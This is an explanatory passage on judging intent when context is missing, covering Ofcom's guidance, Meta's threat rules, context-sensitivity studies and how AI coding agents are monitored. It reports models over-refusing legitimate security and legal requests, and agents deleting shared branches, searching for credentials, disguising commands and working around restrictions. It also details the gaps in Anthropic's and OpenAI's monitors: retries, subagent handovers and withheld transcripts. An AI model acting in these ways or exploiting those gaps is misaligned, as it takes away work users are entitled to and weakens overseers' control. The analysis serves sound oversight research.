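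A moderator who saw only the line about burning, with no named place or known target, would probably lack reasonable grounds to infer that a reasonable person would be alarmed, so the post would stay up. If the man did have the petrol, the moderator would have missed a serious threat.

Missing context can also count against the author. Suppose he had written that he would burn down the Eastfield warehouse with Karen inside, and Karen is a close friend who had been trading insults with him in a pub an hour earlier. The company would have to remove the post, because the words support the inference of a threat and the only evidence against it is a conversation the company can't see. Whether a gap in the record helps or harms the author therefore depends on whether the missing fact would have incriminated or excused him.

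Ofcom also deals with missing facts by choosing a question that can be answered from the record. When someone livestreams a terrorist attack, his motive often isn't known until later, and without it the terrorism offences are hard to apply. Moderators can still see that viewers are likely to fear that he is about to kill someone, so Ofcom suggests using the threat offences to identify the stream as illegal. An AI monitor could often do the same. For example, it can sometimes tell whether a message would frighten its recipient, even if it can't tell whether the sender intends arson.

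The moderator has to judge each new posting separately. If the former colleague warns the night shift by reposting the man's threat, the moderator has to consider her state of mind rather than his, and the same words may be lawful when she shares them.

### What Ofcom changed in 2026

In December 2025, the government made two more offences a priority under the Act: encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, and cyberflashing. Cyberflashing means sending someone a picture of genitals to cause distress, or for sexual gratification while reckless about causing distress. *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) describes the mostly structural changes to the guidance that Ofcom proposed in March 2026. Ofcom would move both offences into the main chapters, merge the chapters on suicide and self-harm, and delete its examples of the coded language people use to get around moderation, since publishing them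 could lead vulnerable users to the content. It adopted the changes on 25 June 2026.

The part of Ofcom's guidance that matters most for judging intent covers cyberflashing. In its first draft, in 2023, Ofcom thought that companies could not infer an intent to cause distress in most cases. In December 2024 it said it had changed its mind. In 2026 it proposed, and then confirmed, that a company can reasonably infer the required state of mind from the sending of the picture alone, unless there is evidence that the recipient consented or people on that service commonly accept such pictures without prior agreement.

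Critics criticised this from both sides. The dating service Grindr, whose users are largely gay and bisexual men, said that exchanging images is routine there, so it would be wrong to presume that everyone who sends one is at least reckless. The Online Safety Act Network and the End Violence Against Women Coalition complained that Ofcom had created an exemption that the law doesn't contain. Ofcom replied that there was no exemption, because the offence always requires intent or recklessness, and on some services senders may have neither.

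Ofcom's answer is sound, but it has moderators rely on a base rate, meaning what is usually true of people who send such pictures on that service, instead of evidence about the individual sender. This is sensible when the base rate is high and the penalty is a deleted picture, but it would be a poor reason to convict anyone.

The November replacement may also have changed the guidance's chapter on child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on proposed amendments to Chapter 4* records that Ofcom consulted on amending that chapter between June and October 2025.

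### Should anyone infer intent one post at a time?

Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, made a broader objection to the 2023 draft on behalf of the Online Safety Act Network. In *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, she argued that the Act regulates how companies design and run their services, and that companies meet their duties through their systems, not by removing individual posts. Yet Ofcom had described a moderator checking each item for the elements of an offence. Woods thought that this would be hard to scale and that the evidence for a mental element can't be the same for a system as for a single post. A system can use signals that a reader of one message doesn't see, such as how often and when someone posts, or which accounts act together.

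She also thought the draft asked for too much proof. She argued that because the regime is civil, companies should apply the civil standard, which requires only that something be more likely than not. She saw no need to examine the state of mind of everyone who passes on the same illegal image.

Ofcom accepted part of this in its December 2024 statement. It says it does not run a "content regulation regime" and won't rule on individual posts, and that companies can moderate under their own terms. It loosened the standard for inferring cyberflashing, as Woods had wanted. For intimate images shared without consent, it told companies to infer that someone who reposts one has no reasonable belief in consent, unless there is evidence that they took appropriate steps to check. But Ofcom maintained that companies must consider state of mind, however hard it is to infer, because it is part of the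 offence. It later added that companies should use any evidence they have of cumulative behaviour or patterns when judging self-harm and cyberflashing content.

Woods is right that a standard for single posts doesn't establish how good a company's system must be. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate, so that 60% of the posts it scores at 60% really are illegal. A company that applies the civil standard can defend removing any one of them, because each was more likely illegal than not. But if it removes 10,000 such posts, 4,000 of them will be lawful. Whether that is acceptable depends on error rates and the harm the errors cause, and the phrase "reasonable grounds to infer" doesn't settle it. Error rates matter even more because, as Woods recounts, the minister responsible for the bill, Lord Parkinson, told Parliament that platforms would not be penalised for wrong calls on individual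 posts and that Ofcom would judge their systems.

### The free-speech objection

Free-speech critics think the threshold is too low. According to Woods, peers from several parties warned in July 2023 that the clause would make companies take down too much. Section 192 gives them good reason to worry. Once reasonable grounds exist, a company must remove the post, even if there are also reasonable grounds to think it was innocent, as long as no recognised defence applies. The post's author gets no hearing before the decision. Companies are also pushed mainly towards removal, because they can breach their duties by leaving illegal posts up, but Ofcom cannot make them carry lawful posts they would rather remove.

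Ofcom replied in 2024 that clear guidance should make companies less likely to remove things out of caution. Companies must also have particular regard to freedom of expression when they design their safety measures. Lord Parkinson told the peers that nobody would have to remove a post on mere suspicion. Woods adds that losing a post intrudes on a speaker's rights much less than a criminal penalty does, and that abuse silences people too, especially members of minorities.

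These replies address the fear that people will be treated as criminals on little evidence. They do less about over-removal, because Ofcom expects many companies to rely on terms that ban more than the law does. Under such terms, a company can remove a post without considering the author's state of mind, such as whether he was joking. The requirement to consider it, which is the most careful part of the scheme, may therefore apply to fairly few of the posts that companies take down.

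### Meta's rules that wait for context

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, handles missing context in nearly the opposite way. Its published standard on violence and incitement lists some rules that Meta enforces only with additional information or context. One covers veiled threats, where the writer doesn't state the violence explicitly. To remove such a post, Meta needs a sign of a threat in the text, such as a reference to a past act of violence, and another sign from outside the text. For example, the target might have reported the post, or someone with local knowledge might confirm that it could lead to imminent violence.

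Under section 192, a company infers what it can from the available record and must then act on the result, whereas Meta's rule leaves a veiled threat up until somebody supplies the missing fact. Meta's rule protects people whose remarks sound sinister only to strangers. But the ordinary reviewer who sees the post first generally can't apply it alone, so much depends on whether the case reaches a specialist team.

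Suppose 1,000 posts in a month break the rule, 50 of them reach the specialists, and the specialists correctly remove 45. Anyone who audits the specialists will find that they caught 90% of the violations they examined. But 955 posts are still up, so the rule's false negative rate is 95.5%. An audit of escalated cases can't reveal this, because no one recorded a decision about veiled threats for the 950 posts that never reached the specialists, so they look like posts that broke no rule.

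The cases that reach Meta's specialists are unlikely to be typical. A politician's staff may have a contact at Meta, and a threat in English may attract a journalist. A shopkeeper who receives a veiled threat in a language that few of the specialists read is much less likely to reach them, even if the danger is greater. Some cases taken up by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, show how much the missing context can matter.

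A platform may not be legally allowed to wait for context in the UK. Ofcom points out that a company does not comply with the Online Safety Act if its terms cover less than UK law does. If the thread around a veiled threat gives reasonable grounds to infer an offence, Meta has to remove the post in the UK, even if it has not reached the company's specialists.

### Does the evidence required rise with the consequence?

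The principle that worse consequences for the speaker should require stronger evidence would explain many of these rules. For example, a judge needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to send someone to prison under section 181, while a company needs only reasonable grounds to take down a post.

A proposed lighter measure is also consistent with this. On 16 November 2026, the minister for online safety laid changes to Ofcom's codes of practice before Parliament, which has 40 days to object. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, says the changes will protect children from suspected illegal content in their recommended feeds while companies assess it. Suspicion is enough for this step because it is temporary and the author loses only part of their audience.

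The principle that heavier penalties need stronger evidence isn't applied to anything beyond removing a post. Section 192 sets a single threshold for deciding that content is illegal, whatever the company then does to the user. The same code changes recommend banning people who generate, share or upload child sexual abuse content, and a ban harms a user far more than a deleted post. Murray also mentions "proportionate" policies for punishing users who share other illegal content, but that concerns the size of the penalty, not the strength of the evidence. Meta's rule doesn't follow the principle either. It requires more evidence when the words are ambiguous, although removing a veiled threat affects its author no more than removing an explicit one.

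The principle is also incomplete, because wrongly doing nothing causes harm too. Suppose that banning an innocent user does three times as much harm as failing to ban a guilty one. A ban is then worth it only if the user is more than 75% likely to be guilty. If failing to ban a guilty user is instead nine times as harmful as banning an innocent one, the threshold falls to 10%. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence where children are in danger, even for a severe penalty.

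Reusing a weak finding for every purpose isn't justified. Ofcom's shortcut on threats, inferring the author's state of mind from how a reasonable person would feel, is defensible when the result is that a post is removed. If the company then bans the warehouse worker for having meant to frighten people, or gives the police his name on that basis, it is relying on an intention that nobody has examined.

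## How often does missing context change the verdict?

Court cases and platform rules show that a missing fact can reverse a verdict, but not how often it does. Researchers have measured this by having people judge the same item with and without its context. In random samples of online comments, the verdict changes for about one in twenty. That rate understates the problem for a monitor, because most comments are harmless with or without context, and the monitor has to find the few that aren't.

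### One comment in twenty

By 2020, researchers had trained many classifiers to detect "toxic" comments, roughly those rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Most of the people who labelled the training data had seen each comment on its own. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this mattered by giving 250 random comments from Wikipedia editors' discussion pages to two separate groups of paid online workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the comment being answered. Three people in each group scored each comment, and their average score decided its label.

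The comment "Great argument!", one of the paper's examples, is hard to judge alone. It was a reply to someone who had just called another person "inherently stupid".

The label changed for 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%:

| | Toxic when seen with context | Harmless when seen with context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic when seen alone | 7 | 4 |
| Harmless when seen alone | 9 | 230 |

If the labels made with context are correct, the people who saw only the comment missed 9 of the 16 toxic ones, a false negative rate of 56%. Their false positive rate was under 2%. The labels therefore differed on few comments overall but on more than half of the toxic ones, though 16 comments are too few to estimate that share precisely. Some of the 13 changes may have nothing to do with context, because two groups of three people would disagree about a few comments even if they all saw the same thing.

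A larger study found that context changed almost the same share of labels. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments that people had already labelled without context and had new raters label them with the previous post in view. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3%. This time, context mostly made comments seem less toxic. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of the comments and rose for 10%. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but it was a reply to someone who had asked for the title of a film. The direction may have reversed because the studies used different websites or different raters, so the share of changed labels is better established than the direction of the change.

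Both studies supplied very little context. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the thread, the workers tended to ignore all of it. Someone who knew the people in the conversation might change many more verdicts.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues had people label another 20,000 comments, half of them with context, and trained several classifiers, some of which could read the previous comment. Surprisingly, reading it didn't consistently improve the classifiers, probably because context-sensitive comments are rare. A classifier has few examples to learn from, and its average score hardly drops if it never learns to use the previous comment. Xenos and colleagues later found that adding the previous comment did reduce the errors of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on comments whose ratings depended on context, an improvement that the average over all comments had hidden.

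Newer systems may do better. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) reports that context was critical for recognising harassment in private messages, and that a system built on language models could outperform older toxicity classifiers. But the older classifiers were trained mostly on public posts, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from context.

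### Contexts written to change the answer

For *CASE-Bench* (2025), Sun, Zhan and colleagues took 450 requests that already sounded dangerous from an existing safety test. They wrote two contexts for each, one meant to make answering safe and one meant to make it unsafe, with details such as who was asking and why. About 21 people judged each of the 900 items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page.

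Context had a statistically significant effect on the judgements (p < 0.0001), meaning that a difference that large would almost never arise by chance alone. The p-value doesn't measure how many verdicts changed. Even that number would be a poor guide to how often context changes verdicts in real traffic, because every request was paired with one context designed to make it look safe and another designed to make it look unsafe.

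Seven language models, all from 2024 or earlier, agreed with the human majority on 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the items. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models disagreed with people particularly often in the safe contexts, where people accepted the explanation but the models still classified the request as unsafe.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each task. Models that looked safe on average were often not safe on all three versions of the same task. They responded unsafely much less often when they turned an ambiguous request into a safer task. If someone asks how quickly a fire would spread through a warehouse, for instance, a chatbot could explain where to put sprinklers and fire doors. The chatbot doesn't have to decide whether a safety officer or an arsonist is asking, because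 the answer helps the first and is of little use to the second.

The experiment closest to judging a speaker's intent is in *Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to write quarrels between relatives, friends and partners. Each conversation had two backstories, one that made a particular character look good and one that made the same character look bad. For example, a mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" may be grieving or controlling. Ninety-one people rated 120 of the conversations, and each person saw only one kind of backstory.

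When people knew the damaging backstory, they judged the character's intentions towards the other person to be worse, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Ratings of how hurtful the individual lines were changed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Knowing the history seems to have changed what people thought of the speaker more than what they thought of each sentence. None of the conversations was about a threat of violence. The history was also always true, whereas in a real family quarrel the daughter and the mother might give different accounts of it.

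### Whether models use what they are told

Giving a model the missing fact doesn't guarantee the model will use it. Shen and colleagues asked three models to find the hurtful lines in the same conversations. GPT-4o improved slightly when given the backstory, but LLaMA-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro got considerably worse when the backstory was damaging. Anthropic found something similar when it tested what to show its auto mode classifier.

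Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as safety judges. They wrote 194 prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know. Explaining these terms to the judges raised their average F1 score by 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. In a separate set of prompts in four other languages, explaining local terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because most of the models already understood them.

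These explanations told the judges what the words meant without changing the correct answer. The judges did much worse when the correct answer did change. In one test, the researchers told them to treat every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. In another, any mention of a sensitive subject counted as unsafe, even a neutral one. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. They changed over twice as many when the researchers kept the same rules but named the categories "1" and "2" and left out any mention of safety. So the judges could follow much of the new policy, but the word "safe" seems to have made them fall back on the standard they had learned in training.

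Adding a sentence of background may not correct a monitor. A company could tell its monitor that its users are comedy writers and that most of the threats they write are for sketches, and the monitor may still flag the sketches. The company won't know whether the sentence helped unless it tests the monitor with and without it.

### "I am a defence lawyer"

Real users sometimes lie about their context. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a stated purpose is an unreliable basis for refusing or helping, because malicious users can hide theirs, and recommends looking mainly at the technical content of the request. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) argues that permission is also hard to verify. Companies hire security professionals to attack their systems and find weak points, but an AI agent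 can't reliably check whether a system's owner has agreed to this. Agents that refused all such work on live systems would be useless to those professionals.

In two studies from 2026, models became less willing to help when they received an honest claim of this kind. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from a contest in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation (for example, "I'm on the blue team") and 11.6% of the rest.

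Students may have mentioned their authorisation mostly when the task sounded dangerous, which would explain some of the difference. The researchers therefore rewrote refused prompts without the claim, and the refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on the next attempt.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which four models received 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". The claim significantly increased refusals in three of the models, while the fourth hardly ever refused anything. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 19% of English paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, but 69% when the user claimed to work for a national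 supreme court. All four models are small enough to run on an office computer, so larger ones may behave differently.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make false ones. That association could be partly justified. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are malicious, and 60% of the malicious requests but only 20% of the honest ones include a claim about the user's profession. Then 60 malicious requests and 1,980 honest ones include the claim. It raises the chance of malice from 1% to about 3%, so a monitor would be right to become slightly more suspicious. But it would be wrong to refuse everyone who makes the claim, because 97% of them are telling the truth.

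Neither study included malicious users who made the same claims, so neither can show how strong a claim is as evidence. That strength would also change over time, since attackers would stop claiming to be lawyers if they noticed the claim made models refuse.

### Two death wishes that were not threats

In July 2022, someone posted a cartoon of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. The post included the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei". Meta removed it for threatening violence, and its automated systems closed the user's appeal without a review, according to JURIST's *Meta restores post about Iran supreme leader* (2023). Meta later restored the post under a newsworthiness exception, but the Oversight Board decided the post didn't need one because it had never broken the rule.

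The deciding fact was that Iranians commonly use the slogan as political rhetoric to mean "down with Khamenei". The setting fitted that reading, since the post criticised the government and appeared days before an official "National Day of Hijab and Chastity". Critics often organise protests around that day, Republic World reported.

The Japanese case began in January 2024 on Threads, another Meta service. A user replied to a post about a news story on Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and his party's undeclared fundraising income. The reply told Kishida to "drop dead" and insulted people who wear glasses. A human reviewer decided the reply broke Meta's rule against calls for death, according to MediaPost's *Meta's Oversight Board Hears First 'Threads' Case*. Meta reversed the decision after the Board took up the case.

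The Oversight Board found no credible threat, again relying on usage. *New Decision Protects Political Speech Critical of Outgoing Japanese Prime Minister* cites experts on how broadly Japanese speakers use the phrase. The fundraising scandal explained why the user was angry. The assassination of former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, and some concern in Japan about political violence, supported the opposite finding.

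Several of the Rabat factors, such as the political context and the likelihood of harm, appear in these cases. But both decisions depended on facts about a language and a country's politics, not on anything private about the person who wrote the post. Those facts apply to nearly everyone who uses the phrase, which makes them the easiest kind of missing context to supply. The Oversight Board told Meta to instruct its reviewers that the slogan is acceptable in the context of Iranian protests. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, Meta complains of its "limited ability to know someone's intent" but accepts the guidance.

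Such guidance can't identify the rare person who uses the slogan and means it. It also wouldn't help with "I'll burn that place down", where the missing fact is about one man.

The two cases also don't show how often Meta makes this mistake. The Board can't hear every appeal, so it prioritizes cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. It doesn't review posts that Meta removed correctly if the users who posted them never complained.

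### Labels made from the text alone

Most classifiers learn from labels. A company or research group shows each message to a few people, combines their answers into one label, and trains the classifier to predict it. If they saw only the message, their label for an ambiguous one is a guess, and training treats that guess as the correct answer.

Of the 20 accounts that post the line about burning, only one means it. Suppose five labellers see the posts without context, and all of them sensibly mark every post as harmless. A classifier trained on many such posts may then give the line a 1% chance of being a threat, although the true figure is 5%. Its confidence reflects how much the labellers agreed, and they all lacked the same fact. If the same labellers prepared the test data, the developers won't notice the error, because the classifier will agree with them on all 20 posts.

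Perspective, a toxicity classifier, was trained on labels from people who hadn't seen the previous post. Xenos and colleagues found that its errors were largest on the comments whose ratings changed most with context. One reply, which accused another commenter of "innate bigotry and racism", answered a remark that foreigners had ruined their own country's environment and were "coming here to do the same". Seven in ten raters who saw only the reply called it toxic, but none of those who also saw the remark did. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the ratings made without context would have wrongly labeled that reply toxic.

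Another weakness of threat labels is that raters can settle them by majority vote without finding out what the writer meant. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), three people labelled each of 30,000 posts. They disagreed on only 676, about 2.3%, over implied threats, how credible a threat was, and whether something was satire. Courts ask much the same questions. The majority decided each dispute, so if two raters thought a post was a threat and the third thought it was a joke, the classifier received the label "threat".

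Developers can keep some of this doubt by training on the share of raters who chose each label, as Xenos and colleagues did. This helps when raters disagree, but not when they all make the same wrong guess, as they did with the 20 posts about burning. Only labels from people who know more can correct those errors, and they are expensive to collect if most messages don't need them.

To identify which messages are worth checking in context, Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much its rating would change if people saw the previous post. Given one comment that depended on context and one that didn't, the model ranked the context-dependent one higher about 80% of the time. A monitor that can't read the rest of a conversation may therefore still be able to tell when it needs to.

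## How are the actions of AI agents monitored today?

An agent's transcript usually contains far more context than a chat message, so a company that monitors agents has to decide how much of the transcript to give the monitor. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code's auto mode receives neither the agent's reasoning nor the results of its commands, while OpenAI's monitors receive the full transcript, including the reasoning.

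The monitors also have different jobs. Auto mode has to approve or block an action before it runs, for a user who doesn't want interruptions. OpenAI built its system to catch misbehavior by its own models inside the company, and at first the system reviewed sessions only after they ended.

### Which actions auto mode checks

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and worried that people who click "approve" all day stop reading the requests. Some users switched the requests off. Others ran the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, but they had to configure each new capability, and any task that needed the network broke the isolation. Auto mode is mainly for the people who had switched the requests off.

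Many actions never reach the classifier. When the programmer says "clean up", the agent might begin by reading files and searching the code, which auto mode always allows because neither can change anything. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, since the programmer can review those edits in version control, the software that keeps a project's saved versions. Version control helps less if an edit overwrites work that nobody had saved there. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and attempts to launch another agent.

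Users can write rules that always allow certain commands, and those commands also bypass the classifier. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one allowing any shell command or any Python script. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

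An action that reaches the classifier goes through a fast stage and sometimes a reasoning stage. In the fast stage, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the published version) answers with a single yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the model allows it. If the model flags it, the model receives the same material again with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the system runs the reasoning stage only where there is some doubt.

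The reasoning stage can correct a hasty reading of the transcript, but it has no more evidence than the fast one.

### How the classifier reads permission

The classifier first checks the action against more than twenty rules for what to block. These rules cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (such as by turning off logging), acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It then looks for an exception, such as installing a package the project already lists, and considers what the user has said. By default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but users can add their company's own servers and services.

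The classifier's instructions are to judge an action by what it does, not how it looks. If the agent writes commands to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the commands. If the agent joins several commands, they count as one action, so the agent can't hide a deletion behind a harmless command.

Permission is harder to judge. An action isn't permitted just because it helps with the user's goal, and a remark like "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission. In an example Anthropic based on one of its own incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion couldn't be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

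In another incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs running on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching the user's files for other credentials. All three agents were trying to do what the user wanted, so a monitor that checked only whether the agent was pursuing the user's goal would have approved all of these actions.

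This strictness causes little delay while the programmer is at her desk, because if she did mean the shared branches, she can say so in one sentence that names them. If she has left the agent to work overnight, the branches stay where they are until morning, but that delay does much less harm than losing a colleague's only copy.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and tool results from the classifier to protect it from persuasion and planted instructions. The classifier can often judge an action without the withheld text. Suppose the agent reads a file containing instructions to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation", and then tries to send them. The classifier never sees the file, but it can block the action because the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent.

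The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where the agent got information such as the unexplained identifier "job abc123". A person reading the full transcript could check this in seconds.

Anthropic compared this design with two others. Giving the classifier the full transcript produced worse results. Anthropic suggests that the extra text makes the transcript harder to follow and gives the agent more chance to sway the verdict. Giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, led it to miss fewer dangerous actions than either other design, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

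The second comparison shows that the user's messages mainly serve to justify actions that look dangerous by themselves. For example, only the user's words can make a command that deletes ten branches acceptable. A classifier blocks too much if it can't see those messages, but when it can, it may mistake a vague remark for permission.

Neither comparison is strong evidence. The test set of real overeager actions has only 52 items, so a few changed verdicts could make one design look better than another. A more capable model might also make better use of the full transcript.

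The agent itself still reads tool results, so a separate program scans them first. If a web page appears to contain planted instructions, the program adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust the page and return to the user's request. An attacker therefore has to get past the scan, take control of the agent, and make it issue a command that looks safe and consistent with the user's wishes to a classifier that never sees the attacker's text.

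### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

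The reasoning stage reverses about 95% of the fast stage's false alarms, which cuts them from around 850 in 10,000 actions to around 40. But careful reasoning can also produce innocent explanations that are false, and this stage releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the fast stage had rightly stopped.

The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those. Even if the 52 were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

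The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on the base rate of overeager actions. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, 10,000 actions would include ten overeager ones. The classifier would block about eight of those, along with 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as deleting something or force-pushing (overwriting the history of the code on the server). But it then found something in the user's messages that resembled permission and did not check how much it covered. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval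 as permission for later actions too.

Teaching the classifier more about dangerous commands would therefore do little to prevent most of these misses. It would have to judge what the user meant to permit, and her messages may not make that clear. When the programmer approved one deletion this morning, she may have been happy for the agent to delete anything similar, or she may have approved only that branch because she had checked it. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the repository, which can show whether a deletion would destroy unsaved work but not what the user agreed to.

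Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode. That advice is sensible, though a user who approves 93% of requests may be reading them less carefully than she thinks.

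### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. An agent that can't delete the shared branches might delete only the local ones, or list the shared ones for the programmer to check. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and brings in the user if it can reach her.

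Because auto mode lets the agent keep working after a block, a false positive usually means only one more attempt. Auto mode can therefore remain usable even when most of its blocks are mistaken. If it stopped work at every block, long tasks would be very frustrating.

Because a blocked agent can retry, the miss rate for single actions can understate how often a persistent agent would eventually get a forbidden action through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, an agent that made three attempts would succeed at least once 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier reads much the same transcript each time and will probably reach the same verdict. The agent is also instructed not to work around the block, and a limit on consecutive blocks helps contain the risk.

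### When one agent gives work to another

A coding agent often divides a large task among subagents, each of which does one part and reports back. This can make an unauthorised action look authorised. Suppose the programmer says only "clean up the project", and the main agent launches a subagent with the instruction "Delete the remote branches search-test, old-login and payments-draft." Inside the subagent's session, that instruction takes the place of the user's message. A classifier that read only this session would find explicit permission to delete the branches, which the programmer never gave.

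Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the main agent hands the work to the subagent. The classifier still has access to the programmer's own words at that point, so it can detect that the main agent chose the three branches itself and block the subagent from starting.

The subagent's actions then go through the same checks as any other agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case a web page or file it read took control of it. If the review finds a problem, Anthropic's system attaches a warning to the results and passes them to the main agent. The warning may stop the main agent from relying on the results, but it can't undo what the subagent has already done, such as deleting a branch.

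Limits on permission are probably easier to lose than permission itself. Suppose the programmer had said "delete the merged branches, but keep Priya's", and the main agent told the subagent only to delete the merged branches. The classifier might not notice at the handover that the exception was missing. Nothing in the subagent's session would then mention Priya, so deleting her branches would look like exactly what the user ordered.

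The same thing happens in offices, where a manager's "see if we can drop this supplier" can reach a junior employee as "cancel the contract". But the employee can ask the manager what she meant. A subagent's monitor could similarly check the task against the user's request if the system passed along the user's original messages with each task, though the monitor would then have a longer transcript to read.

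### OpenAI's monitoring in March 2026

By March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring nearly all the coding agents its staff used. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most capable model at the time, and it reviewed everything an agent had seen, written and done. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that this review happened after a session ended.

OpenAI's safety and security teams investigated about 1,000 conversations that triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many came from employees who were provoking the agents as a test, so the number doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

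OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, and had found others that they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly weak test, because employees report the misbehaviour they notice, which is likely to be the more obvious kind. If staff reported 30 incidents and the monitor had flagged all 30, OpenAI would still not know how many others the monitor had missed.

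The misbehaviour resembled what Anthropic had seen. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI found its models too willing to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal, particularly when the wording of the request encouraged it. Some agents encoded commands to disguise them, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

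That last conclusion would be hard to reach with a monitor that reads only actions. An agent that disguises a command may be trying to finish the user's task despite an obstacle, or it may be hiding something from the user, and its written reasoning is often the best evidence of which. Anthropic's classifier blocks the command in either case, so the agent's motive doesn't affect the decision. OpenAI needs to identify the motive because it wants to correct the model, and an overeager model needs different training from a deceptive one.

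### The layers OpenAI added

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered monitoring system the company had by October 2026. The layers are, in order, activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. The system is meant to let people step in before an incident gets worse, which reviewing finished sessions often can't do.

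Activation probes monitor an agent's internal computation, so they don't rely on what the agent writes. As a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to appear when a model is being deceptive. Probes take little enough computation to run on every token. But a probe's score only hints that something may be wrong, and it can't show what the agent did or whether the user agreed to it.

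A model-based reviewer can read the user's request alongside the agent's actions. If a probe reacts while the agent is deleting branches, the reviewer can check whether the user named those branches and told the agent to delete them. Like the reasoning stage of auto mode, the reviewer is limited to the material it receives.

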